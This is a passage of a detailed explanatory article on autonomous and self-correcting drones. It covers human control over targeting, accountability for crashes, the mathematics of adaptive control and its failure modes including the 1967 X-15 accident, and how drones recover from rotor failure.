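# Autonomous drones that adapt and repair themselves: human control, responsibility and governance

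## Drones, autonomy and the people who can be held to account

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries out some of its functions without human action. Almost every drone on sale meets this definition, because software keeps it level in the air. Many also navigate on their own, keep flying with a damaged part, or redistribute the work when a swarm (several drones that coordinate on a shared task) loses a member, and some armed drones select what to strike. Engineers have good reason to build such functions, because drones face wind, wear and radio jamming. But each function moves a decision that a pilot would once have made into software that someone wrote earlier, and when a flight ends in harm it can be hard to say who should answer for it. Some kinds of self-correction leave the answer about as clear as before, while others make it much less clear, and the central problem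 of the subject is telling them apart.

Suppose a drone with four rotors is carrying a parcel across a town. One motor is wearing out and gives less thrust than it should. The flight software drives that motor harder, so the drone stays level and nobody on the ground notices a problem. Ten minutes later the motor reaches its limit, and the drone falls and injures a woman on the pavement.

In a war, the same airframe with the same failing motor might carry an explosive charge instead of a parcel. If the software compensates and the drone flies on, it could come down short of the vehicle it was meant to hit and injure a woman in the street. Mechanically the event is the same, but an aviation regulator and an insurer would deal with the delivery, while the attack would fall under a chain of command and the law of armed conflict. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023),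 the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces, does not apply to unarmed platforms. Yet an investigator would want to know much the same things in both cases: who knew that the motor was weak, who could have brought the drone down early, and who had decided that it should keep going.

### The feedback loop and the layers above it

A drone's flight controller, the small computer that drives the motors, runs through four steps, typically hundreds of times a second. It senses rotation and acceleration with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Every sensor is noisy, so it combines the readings to estimate the aircraft's attitude, speed and position. It then decides, which here means only that it subtracts the estimated state from the desired one and computes a correction from the difference. Finally, it acts by changing the speed of the motors. The sensors measure the result, and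 the cycle starts again.

Many small drones compute the correction with some version of this formula:

u = K_P · e + K_I · ∫ e dt + K_D · de/dt

Here e is the error, u is the correction sent to the motors, and the three K's are gains, numbers the developer sets in advance. The middle term compensates when a motor weakens. It adds up the error over time, so a slight but persistent tilt produces a growing command until the tilt disappears. In a simplified example, each motor needs 50% of its full command to hover, and thrust rises in proportion to the command. A motor that has lost a fifth of its thrust then needs 62.5%, and one that has lost half needs 100%, which leaves no reserve for a gust. Until a motor reaches that limit, the aircraft flies much as it did when new, so compensation can hide a fault.

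Keeping the aircraft level in this way is called stabilisation, and it is the lowest layer of a drone's software. The next layer, navigation, works out where the aircraft is and what path to follow. In Ukraine, where Russian jamming often cuts satellite positioning, some drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps, according to former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Task planning sits above navigation and decides which delivery to make next, whether to turn back on a low battery, or which member of a swarm should search which field.

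Some weapons also select targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the computing system that does this as one that compares camera images with preloaded examples and steers toward a match, without understanding the situation as an operator would.

Each layer passes goals to the layer below and receives reports from it. If a motor is failing but the stabilisation software reports only that the aircraft is level, neither the planning software nor the person watching a screen receives any sign that the flight should end.

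### Stating autonomy function by function

Calling a drone autonomous is therefore informative only if we specify which functions it performs by itself. A delivery drone may take off, navigate and land without a pilot but have no ability to select targets. An armed drone may need a pilot for its whole route and still home in on the target by itself at the end.

Policy also affects how autonomous a drone is considered to be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission cycle by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as supervised by an operator. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. The same aircraft would count as more or less autonomous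 if its owner changed a setting and an order.

People and software can share even a single function, such as target selection. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for radars. People can launch it without knowing where a target is. They have already classed active hostile radars as lawful targets, compiled the library of radar signatures and set how close a match must be. The weapon then searches for emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match, or breaks off if the radar goes silent. The software therefore selects the particular radar within a category that people have chosen. Sari argues that no one can verify the individual target at launch, because there is no individual target yet.

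The usual shorthand for all this is the position of the human relative to "the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the terms to American weapon categories:

- Human in the loop: the weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous.
- Human on the loop: the weapon can select and engage targets, while an operator monitors it and can halt an engagement. The Pentagon calls this operator-supervised.
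- Human out of the loop: once somebody has activated it, the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This is "full autonomy".

The wording of official definitions of autonomous weapons is not fully settled. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon's revised definition dropped the word "human" before "operator", though the Pentagon still defines an operator as a person. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, uses "identify, select, and engage", while the Pentagon uses only "select" and "engage".

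A larger difficulty is that "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe human control over targeting and leave out the aircraft's other functions. No human is in the loop for stabilising a four-rotor drone, because no one could correct four motors hundreds of times a second. A commander may be in the loop for choosing a target but have no part in the decision to keep flying with a failing motor. The human role can also change mid-flight. An operator who supervises over a radio link is no longer on the loop if jamming breaks that link.

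### Who stands around the drone

A drone is "sociotechnical", meaning that its behaviour comes from people and procedures as well as hardware and code. The table lists these people and what each could normally know and change in the example of the weakening motor.

| Person or body | What they can know | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Component supplier | How the motor or chip performs on a test bench; often not which aircraft it ends up in | The part, its warnings, the choice of customers |
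| Developer | How the software responds in simulation and tests | The code, the limits on compensation, what the software records |
| Integrator | How the parts behave together and how much spare thrust the airframe has | The choice of parts, the alarm thresholds, what reaches the pilot's screen |
| Approving authority | The test evidence that others submit | The conditions of approval, or whether to approve at all |
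| Operating organisation | The fleet's history, past incidents, local conditions | Routes, training, staffing, when to ground an aircraft |
| Remote pilot or commander | The purpose of the flight and whatever the interface displays | Whether to launch, the mission's limits, an abort if the link holds |
| Maintainer | The physical state of the motor between flights | Whether to replace it and release the aircraft |

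Knowledge and power belong to different people here. The developer understands how the compensation works but is not present on the day. The pilot is present but knows about the motor only if the integrator chose to show it on the screen. The maintainer could have found the wear by hand if the operating organisation had scheduled an inspection.

Some rules try to connect autonomous weapons to people who can be held to account. The Department of Defense requires that the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The weapon needs a new review if a substantially different algorithm takes it outside the approved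 scope. It is uncertain how long these rules will last. Just Security reports that a White House memorandum has ordered the department to review and update them within 90 days.

The supplier's position is often the weakest. In August 2026, Andrew Kramer of the New York Times described Russian attack drones with small Nvidia computers inside (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs. It said that it sells the product to students, developers and startups but not in Russia, and that resellers offer it widely. A company in that position can know almost nothing about the weapon, even if it knows a great deal about its chip.

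### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Knowing who could have prevented the injury does not settle who is accountable for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as something that an actor owes to a forum. The actor must explain what it did and give reasons for it, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens notes elsewhere that both the actor and the forum may be either individuals or agencies.

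In the delivery case, the actor could be the company that runs the drones and the forum an aviation authority. The company hands over its flight logs, and inspectors ask why it kept flying an aircraft whose motor command had been rising slowly for a week. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, they suspend the company's permission to fly. But if the software kept no record of how hard it was driving the motor, the company can only guess at the answer, and the forum has little to judge.

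Moral responsibility, by contrast, means being a fitting target of blame or praise for an outcome. Philosophers commonly require that the person had some control over what happened and some awareness of what they were doing. A maintainer who signed off the motor without looking at it deserves blame even if no inspector finds out.

Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it may not require moral fault. Under a strict liability rule, the delivery company would pay the injured woman because it flew the aircraft, even if its staff had done everything properly and nobody was to blame. In war, by contrast, a commander may be fully to blame for launching a drone he knew to be faulty, yet never appear before any forum.

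The drone itself does not fill any of these roles. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, said in KIOS's *Killer robots*, a radio report on the Geneva talks of November 2026, that "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law" and that the commander remains accountable. It is harder to say whether a commander can properly explain what adaptive software did.

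### What is in use in late 2026

Delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline already fly drones that navigate their own routes while remote staff supervise them. In war, the best-documented kind of autonomy is used at the end of an attack. According to Mother Jones, many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry software that takes control in the last 500 metres. El HuffPost describes the Ukrainian version, "target lock", in which an operator finds and marks the target on the video feed and the software keeps following it if jamming cuts the link.

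VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack with a Ukrainian drone called Bumblebee. The crew checked the image of a warehouse against a digital map, and the pilot flipped a switch. The drone dived, lost its connection and still hit the wall. According to its maker's documents, Bumblebee has flown more than 1,000 combat flights. But drones piloted entirely by humans remain numerous and cause most of the casualties.

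Claims that software chooses the target need more care. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Teslova (2026) cites experts who say Ukraine's Hornet drone can identify and track targets after being launched toward a designated area. El HuffPost, however, lists the Hornet among the drones that use target lock, and quotes Zhluktenko's view that every system now deployed keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. Both accounts could be true of different versions or settings, but outsiders cannot easily check. The evidence for older cases is no stronger. Based on a 2021 United Nations report, some analysts believe that Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacked people autonomously in Libya, but the manufacturer disputes this. Ukrainian intelligence has described the Russian V2U, which appeared in February 2025, as autonomous.

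The most serious recent allegation concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. According to Kramer, people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and the software was then to choose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

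Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same reporting, says that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that the group of about six sent no radio signals, and that Ukrainian specialists who read the unencrypted computer found terrain images and code for recognising types of target. This is decent evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but weaker evidence that the software was choosing targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. The case that the software chose targets rests on the code, which Ukrainian officials have described but no independent examiner is reported to have checked. The reporters saw wreckage of two other drones, but not of the one that killed.

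According to Kramer, the drone crashed into a wall while trying to navigate toward the gas station, a detail that the phrase "fully autonomous" tends to obscure. If Kramer is right, the function that failed that day was navigation, and the three people died before target selection was complete.

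## Adaptive control: how a drone corrects its own flight

The control loop that keeps a drone level sits below navigation, and engineers have been trying to make that loop correct itself since the 1950s. A basic flight controller keeps the gains it was given, while an adaptive controller changes its gains or other internal parameters during flight in response to measured error. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), which reviews an early adaptive controller on a rocket plane, uses an older definition: a system capable of "changing its parameters through an internal process of measurement, evaluation, and adjustment".

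A controller can compensate for a fault without adapting in this sense. The integral term of a fixed-gain controller makes up for weak motors, so the drone holds its height. But the gains stay the same, so the drone reacts more slowly because the weaker motors produce less thrust for each correction. An adaptive controller would also raise the gains to restore the drone's responsiveness. The table compares adaptive control with the methods that people most often confuse with it.

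| Method | What changes in flight | Response to motors that have lost thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-gain control | Only the command | Restores the height; reactions slow down |
| Robust control | Only the command | Stays stable if the loss is within the range the designer allowed for |
| Gain scheduling | The gains, which the software looks up in a table prepared in advance | Helps only if the table has an entry for this condition; most tables list speeds and altitudes |
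| Adaptive control | The gains, by a rule that uses the measured error | Raises the gains until the response looks normal |
| Frozen neural network | The network's inputs and outputs, but none of its weights | Compensates if the training included similar losses |
| Online learning | The model itself | Fits the loss from new data, so the result depends on the flight |

Each method has a drawback. Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, note that robust control can be overcautious because it chooses commands for the worst case. A frozen network cannot represent disturbances more varied than those it was trained on, and online learning is sensitive to how it is tuned.

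Many designs also mix the methods. In the controller that Zhou and colleagues built, the neural network does not change after training, but its input includes 76 numbers that describe the current disturbance. The software re-estimates all 76 at every control step, within ranges that the developers chose beforehand. Someone who has to approve this drone therefore needs to know which numbers change, by what rule, and within what limits, because the question of whether it "learns in flight" is too vague to be useful.

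### Following a reference model

The classic form of adaptive control compares the aircraft with a reference model, an equation for how the developer would like it to respond. One dimension is enough to show how this works. Let x be the drone's vertical speed and u the motor command, measured from the hover setting:

dx/dt = a·x + b·u

Here a describes how the speed changes by itself, through drag for instance, and b describes how strongly the motors act on it. Nobody knows either number exactly, and b drops when the motors wear. The reference model has the same form, but its numbers come from the developer:

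dx_m/dt = −a_m·x_m + b_m·r

The pilot or the navigation software supplies r, the commanded speed, and a_m is positive, so the model settles smoothly. The controller computes its command from two adjustable gains:

u = k_x·x + k_r·r

If a and b were known, the developer could simply calculate the right gains. They are k_x* = −(a + a_m)/b and k_r* = b_m/b, and with them the drone would behave exactly like the model. Since a and b are unknown, the gains start from a guess, and the software corrects them using the error e = x − x_m. Write Δ_x = k_x − k_x* and Δ_r = k_r − k_r* for the amounts by which the gains are wrong. Subtracting the model's equation from the drone's gives

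de/dt = −a_m·e + b·(Δ_x·x + Δ_r·r)

The first term makes the error decay. The second, which comes from the wrong gains, keeps feeding it. The adaptation laws are

dk_x/dt = −γ·e·x and dk_r/dt = −γ·e·r

where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. Suppose the pilot commands a climb, so that r is positive, and the drone climbs more slowly than the model, so that e is negative. Then −γ·e·r is positive and k_r rises, which gives the motors a larger command. The rule never identifies the cause of the slow climb.

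To show that this works, engineers use a method of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. It consists in finding a quantity, somewhat like energy, that can never increase. Here it is

V = ½·e² + (b/2γ)·(Δ_x² + Δ_r²)

Differentiating V and inserting the equations above gives

dV/dt = −a_m·e² + b·e·(Δ_x·x + Δ_r·r) − b·e·(Δ_x·x + Δ_r·r) = −a_m·e²

The adaptation laws are chosen so that the terms with the unknown gain errors cancel. The remainder is never positive, so V never grows, and the error and both gains stay bounded. Because V cannot fall below zero, the sum of e² over the whole flight is finite. If r is bounded, e also cannot change abruptly, so it must shrink to zero.

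The proof depends on several assumptions. The numbers a and b must stay constant, or nearly constant, while the gains adjust. The developer must know the sign of b, because with the wrong sign the rule would make every error worse. The sensors must be exact, and no outside disturbance may push the drone. The motors must respond at once and never reach their limits. Real drones violate most of these assumptions to some degree. The proof also does not limit how long the error takes to vanish, so the drone could crash first.

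The gains also do not have to reach their true values. The formula for dV/dt contains e but neither Δ_x nor Δ_r, so the gains stop changing once the error is zero. Take a = −1, b = 2 and a_m = b_m = 4. The true gains are k_x* = −1.5 and k_r* = 2, but if the commanded speed stays constant, any pair that adds up to 0.5 can hold that speed without error. With k_x = −0.5 and k_r = 1, the drone flies at exactly the commanded speed. It responds half as fast as the model, but this shows only when the command changes.

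Varied commands would expose the difference, and control engineers call this condition sufficient excitation. Methods that first estimate a and b and then compute gains from them depend heavily on it. In simulations of one such case, *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) found that these methods could perform poorly when the system received too little excitation, even if they started from a stable controller. A delivery drone flying a long, straight leg receives very little excitation, so an investigator who recovers the gains after a crash can't simply infer from them how badly worn the motors were.

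### A fault that the controller hides

Suppose a drone needs 55% of its maximum thrust command to hover, which leaves a reserve of 45%. Then the effectiveness of all four rotors, meaning the thrust they produce for a given command, falls to 60% of its original value. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists wear and battery depletion among the causes of such losses. If thrust rises in proportion to the command, hovering now takes 55/0.6, or about 92%. An adaptive height controller finds this value by itself. It needs one more adjustable number than the controller above, a constant command that supports the drone's weight. A rule of the same kind can adjust this number.

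On the screen the height looks normal, while the reserve has fallen from 45% to 8%.

| Effectiveness | Command needed to hover | Reserve | Greatest upward acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 45% | 0.82 g |
| 80% | 69% | 31% | 0.45 g |
| 70% | 79% | 21% | 0.27 g |
| 60% | 92% | 8% | 0.09 g |
| 55% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The last column shows what the drone has lost. A healthy drone descending at 2 metres a second can stop within about 25 centimetres. At 60% effectiveness it needs more than 2 metres, even if the motors respond instantly, which matters a great deal when it is descending over a doorstep. The weakened drone also has trouble with wind, because a drone holds its position by leaning into the wind, and leaning leaves less thrust to hold it up. The healthy drone can lean 57 degrees without sinking, but the weakened one can lean only 24. At 55% effectiveness the drone can just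 hover in still air, and below that it sinks.

An integral term alone would also have hidden the loss of height, but the drone would have responded more slowly to small commands, which an attentive pilot might have noticed. Adaptive gains remove that clue too, so there may be no visible symptom until a climb or a stop needs more than the remaining 8%.

Flights of the X-15 rocket plane, which had a pilot on board, provide evidence of this kind of masking. NASA counted ten persistent or component failures in the plane's adaptive system over 65 flights. A pilot detected one, which he reported as a directional mistrim, and eight went unnoticed until maintenance technicians found them. Backup channels and safety monitors also helped mask failures, so the count does not isolate the effect of adaptation. Pilots also complained about losing a familiar sign that the landing gear had extended, because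 the system automatically cancelled the small changes in balance that normally follow.

The masking is avoidable, because the software already computes the 92% command it sends to the motors. In this example, an alarm set at a hover command of 80% would go off once effectiveness fell to 69%. Software can also estimate the fault itself. Wafi (2026), in *Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation*, designs an observer, a program that runs a model of the drone beside the real one and infers motor and sensor faults from the difference. Wafi proves that the estimate converges to the true value for constant faults without disturbances. For faults that change slowly amid bounded disturbances, the proof guarantees only that the error stays bounded. Wafi tested the method in simulation, but an approach like this produces a number that someone can log, display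 and question later. Adaptive gains alone don't provide a comparable record, because many different faults could produce the same values.

### When adaptation makes a drone unstable

The reserve can also disappear because the adaptation itself goes wrong. Suppose a drone should hover, so r and x_m are zero, and it does hover, but the speed sensor picks up a small vibration n. The measured speed is then n, and so is the measured error. The first adaptation law becomes

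dk_x/dt = −γ·n²

A square is never negative, so the vibration does not average out. The gain drifts steadily toward stronger feedback, even though there is nothing to correct.

This would be harmless in the one-dimensional equation, because stronger negative feedback never destabilises it. But the equation leaves out the time a real motor takes to reach a new speed. Control engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics. With the delay, a strong correction arrives late, pushes the aircraft past the target and triggers an even stronger correction the other way.

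Charles Rohrs and colleagues made the problem famous with *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985). In their best-known example, the designer assumes the system dx/dt = −x + 2u, but the simulated system also has a fast, well-damped response that many designers would have ignored. That response makes the loop unstable once the feedback gain exceeds about 17. Under a persistent sinusoidal disturbance, the gain drifts upward until the system diverges. The proofs of the time were correct but relied on assumptions that real machines do not meet.

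Several methods limit the drift. A dead zone stops adaptation whenever the error is no larger than the expected noise. A leakage term slowly pulls the gains back toward preset values but leaves a small error. Projection keeps the gains within a range people set in advance. Designers can also add runtime assurance, a simpler, verified monitor that takes over near a safety limit.

Motor limits need a separate remedy. If a drone still has an error at 100% command, the adaptation law keeps raising the gains, even though the motors cannot produce more thrust. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky calculate which part of the error comes from the limit and adapt only to the rest.

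L1 adaptive control, which Naira Hovakimyan and Chengyu Cao set out in a 2010 book, separates fast estimation from fast action. A predictor computes how the aircraft should be moving, and the difference between prediction and measurement gives a quick estimate of the disturbance. A low-pass filter then removes rapid changes from the correction before it reaches the motors. The designer can therefore speed up the estimation without sending the motors commands they cannot follow, but the drone leaves disturbances uncorrected if they change faster than the filter allows. Petros Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues argued in 2014 that with very fast adaptation the method behaves much like an ordinary linear controller, and they disputed its claims to greater robustness. That resemblance may be welcome to someone who has to approve the software, because engineers have standard tools for measuring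 how much delay a linear controller tolerates.

### The X-15 accident of 1967

On 15 November 1967 the US Air Force pilot Michael Adams died when the third X-15 broke up in flight. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the first and, as of 2014, only fatal accident of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

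The system, called the MH-96, used a reference model but adjusted its gain by a practical rule without a stability proof. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, then lowered it just enough to keep the oscillation small. Pilots rated the aircraft highly, especially during reentry. However, the rule could leave the gain too high. Control surfaces have little effect in the thin air at high altitude, so the gain rose to its maximum. They regained their effect during descent, but play in the mechanical linkage delayed the drop in gain. Large or rapid pilot commands could also saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation that was meant to lower the gain. NASA reports that on two flights the pilot briefly lost roll control because pitch corrections used all the movement of the tail surfaces, which controlled both axes.

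Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct Adams's final flight. One minute after the X-15 dropped from its carrier aircraft, arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment disturbed the electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported that warning lights for the computer and the instruments had come on, and later that he had lost the pitch and roll dampers. Ground control acknowledged the problems but kept assuring him that the flight looked good, while the nose was drifting to the right. Just under four minutes after launch, Adams said he was in a spin.

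The pilot recovered from the spin after three turns, but the aircraft was now in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues attribute the destruction to the structural loads from this oscillation, so the adaptive system did destroy the aircraft. But the accident started with the electrical disturbance, which was caused by an experiment that management had never required to undergo environmental tests. The displays made matters worse because the main attitude instrument had two modes, and Adams's control inputs suggest that he was reading it as if it were in the other one. He had no reliable backup at high altitude. Adams also made mistakes under an extremely high workload.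 He left the yaw error uncorrected and apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed to manual control of the small steering rockets. If he had disengaged it, the oscillation would probably not have occurred. The flight was also very likely recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction.

Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, also stress that the technical failures influenced the pilot's decisions. This makes it hard to separate the technical and human causes neatly. Shorter accounts still tend to separate them. For example, a photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to a "non-robust adaptive controller". The caption doesn't mention the displays or the ground crew.

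The X-15 also oscillated under its conventional stability system. *Operational Experiences and Characteristics of the X-15 Flight Control System* (Tremant, 1962) covers the aircraft's first 45 flights, which used that system, and describes limit cycles, mainly in roll. The pilot selected the gains in the conventional system, whereas the adaptive MH-96 was designed to move toward the edge of instability.

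In 2008, Dydek and colleagues simulated Adams's flight with the MH-96 and with their own modern adaptive controller. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness on one control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted in heading and departed from its path, much as the real one did. With their controller, it completed the manoeuvre. Their conclusion that a controller of this kind would have made every X-15 flight safe goes further than the simulation can support. The 80% figure is an assumption, the model did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, and even with a better controller he would have had the same confusing instrument and the same reassurance from the ground.

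### Adaptation with neural networks

The adaptation laws above assume that the developer knows the form of the equation but not the numbers in it. The wind around a fast-moving drone is hard to describe with such an equation. Neural-Fly, which Caltech researchers published in 2022, became the standard example of how to deal with this problem. The team trained a neural network on 12 minutes of flight data from different winds to capture what the aerodynamic effects had in common, then froze the network. In flight, the software adjusted only a small set of coefficients that combined the network's outputs to suit the current wind. The drone followed its path in winds of up to 12.1 metres a second with clearly smaller errors than with the older controllers tested.

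Zhou and colleagues' controller adjusts the shape of the building blocks during flight as well as their coefficients. They tested it on small Crazyflie drones in changing wind, close to the ground, and with a swinging payload that weighed 20% as much as the drone. The controller tracked position up to 60–70% better than other adaptive controllers in simulation, but only up to 30% better on real drones. For the real drones, they cut the adaptation speed to a fifth to avoid aggressive behaviour. The performance guarantee they cite for this type of online update covers convex problems, in which any local minimum is also the global one, but their estimation problem is not convex.

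Masking also happens with learned adaptation, as their method shows. At each step the software predicts the drone's next state, subtracts the prediction from the measurement, and treats the difference as a disturbance. A downdraught and a weak motor both appear as a downward force. The controller compensates for both without needing to tell them apart, although a wise operator would fly on through a downdraught but land because of a weak motor.

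No single controller is best for every flight. In simulated flights of a Crazyflie, *Adaptive SINDy* (2026) compared a method that builds explicit equations from flight data with three others, including the learning method behind Neural-Fly. The equation-based method had the lowest error on a figure-of-eight path, averaging 10.5 centimetres (root mean square), with 95% of errors below 16.1 centimetres. The Neural-Fly method did better on a circle.

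Classical adaptive control still performs well on hardware. *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026) reports hovering tests in which a tiny robot used the type of control derived above. Mean position error along the three axes was 15%, 44% and 35% lower than with the benchmark controller on the same robot. Some methods compensate well without adapting anything. Incremental inversion measures the acceleration that the last command produced and computes only the change still needed. In simulations with wind, wrong model parameters and degraded sensors, *A Comparative Study of INDI and NDI with Nonlinear Disturbance Observer* (2026) found that incremental inversion matched or outperformed a method that estimates disturbances explicitly.

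Failures are more informative than small differences in accuracy, and adaptation does not always cause them. *Dual-Channel Adaptive NMPC for Quadrotor under Instantaneous Impact and Payload Disturbances* (2025) simulated a half-kilogram load dropping 80 centimetres onto a drone flying in a circle. One adaptive controller diverged under large payload disturbances because it described the drone's attitude with three angles, a method that breaks down mathematically at certain orientations.

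Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing seven controllers, five of them adaptive, in one simulator. Without any disturbance, all seven completed every flight, with average position errors between 3.0 and 7.4 centimetres. A non-adaptive controller that plans ahead had an error of 4.0 centimetres, better than three of the adaptive ones. The learned controller among those three also held its heading poorly, with an error of 14 degrees. Three controllers were tested in gusts of up to 5 metres a second, and they too completed every flight, but with growing errors. The differences became large when the drone carried off-centre loads of up to twice its own mass. A basic non-adaptive controller degraded badly, while two adaptive ones kept high success rates. Delay also destabilised the basic controller, even though its gains are fixed. On a circular path, it coped with a delay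 of 0.06 seconds but became unstable at 0.07. The simulator can also weaken rotors, but it does not model complete rotor failure, which requires other methods of recovery.

The benchmark scores each flight by position error, heading error and success rate, and counts a flight as failed if the drone strays more than 5 metres from its intended position. None of these scores measures how much thrust the drone has left, so a drone hovering in calm air at 92% of its maximum command would pass on all three.

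## Self-healing: how a drone or a swarm recovers from damage

When a drone's motor stops, the software has to detect the failure and fly the aircraft in a different way. Raising the control gains does not help, because the motor no longer responds to any command. Engineers use the term "self-healing" for this ability to detect a fault or a loss and reconfigure the system to keep it working. The term is an overstatement, because the software does not repair the motor.

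Self-healing differs from redundancy, which means carrying spares, such as eight rotors where four would do. It also differs from graceful degradation, in which performance falls little by little as parts fail. A swarm of ten camera drones that loses one has degraded gracefully if it delivers a map with a strip missing, and has healed itself if the other nine photograph that strip as well. A fail-safe landing gives up the mission to avoid something worse, whereas self-healing keeps a damaged aircraft flying, possibly above people. Almost all commercial flight controllers have fail-safes for a low battery, a lost signal or a breach of the permitted area, according to *An Evaluation of Self-Adaptive Mechanisms for Misconfigurations in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* by Purandare, Al Islam and colleagues.

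### From an odd reading to a new controller

A single drone recovers in four steps. It detects that something is wrong, finds the faulty part (isolation), measures how bad the fault is (estimation), and changes how it flies (reconfiguration).

Like Wafi's observer, a detector usually compares the sensor readings with a model of the drone. Noise keeps the difference, called the residual, from ever being exactly zero, so the developer has to decide how large it may get before the software raises an alarm. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and the alarm goes off whenever the residual is more than three standard deviations (3σ) from zero. A healthy drone's residual exceeds this limit in only 0.27% of readings, but at 100 readings a second that makes about 16 false alarms a minute. If the software switched off a rotor at each alarm, even a healthy drone would soon be unable to fly.

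The usual remedy is to require the signal to persist. The table shows the downside of this when a real fault shifts the average residual by 3σ.

| Alarm rule | False alarms on a healthy drone | Average time to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| One reading beyond 3σ | 16 a minute | 0.02 s |
| Two in a row beyond 3σ | One every 23 minutes | 0.06 s |
| Three in a row beyond 3σ | One every 6 days | 0.14 s |
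| One reading beyond 5σ | One every 5 hours | 0.44 s |

In free fall, a drone drops 10 centimetres in 0.14 seconds and almost a metre in 0.44. The figures also hold only if each reading is independent of the last. Real vibration often lasts for several readings, so requiring a signal to persist helps less in practice than it does here.

In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a drone that goes through all four steps. To detect a stopped motor, the software divides each motor's measured speed by its commanded speed and registers a failure if the result is 20% or less. Each motor reports its own speed, so the software detects the failure and isolates it to a specific motor at the same time.

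A lost propeller is harder to detect because the motor keeps spinning. The software calculates the thrust the motor speeds should produce and compares it with how the drone accelerates and rotates. The missing lift and the missing torque about three axes give four equations, which the software solves for the thrust lost at each of the four rotors. If the loss at one rotor exceeds 80% of a motor's maximum thrust, the software treats that propeller as gone and sets the rotor's thrust limit to zero in the controller. The controller plans the best commands for the next second and updates this plan 200 times a second.

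Unlike a slow change in adaptive gains, such a switch is a definite event that the software can log. It happens when a number crosses a limit chosen by a person, and the software identifies the failed rotor and changes modes. However, a worn motor that has lost 40% of its thrust could stay below both limits. The team expects its method to detect partial losses too, but it tested only complete failures.

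### Flying without one rotor

A quadrotor uses its four motors to control total thrust, roll, pitch and yaw (rotation about the vertical axis, which sets the heading) independently. With only three working motors, it has to give up control of one of these.

If a quadrotor's front left rotor stops, the rear right rotor would tip the drone over, so the software cuts that rotor's thrust to almost zero and the other two carry the whole weight. These two are on the same diagonal and turn in the same direction, so they twist the body the opposite way, and no other rotor cancels the twist. The drone spins faster until air resistance balances the twist. The software stops controlling the heading and controls only the height and the direction of tilt. This is enough to steer, because a quadrotor moves in the direction it tilts.

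The manoeuvre takes a lot of spare thrust. The parcel drone that hovers at 55% of its maximum would need 110% from each of the two working rotors, so it would come down. A drone that hovers at 40% would need 80% and could stay up, though it would be much less agile. Without drag, the greatest sideways acceleration at constant height is

a = g · √((T/mg)² − 1)

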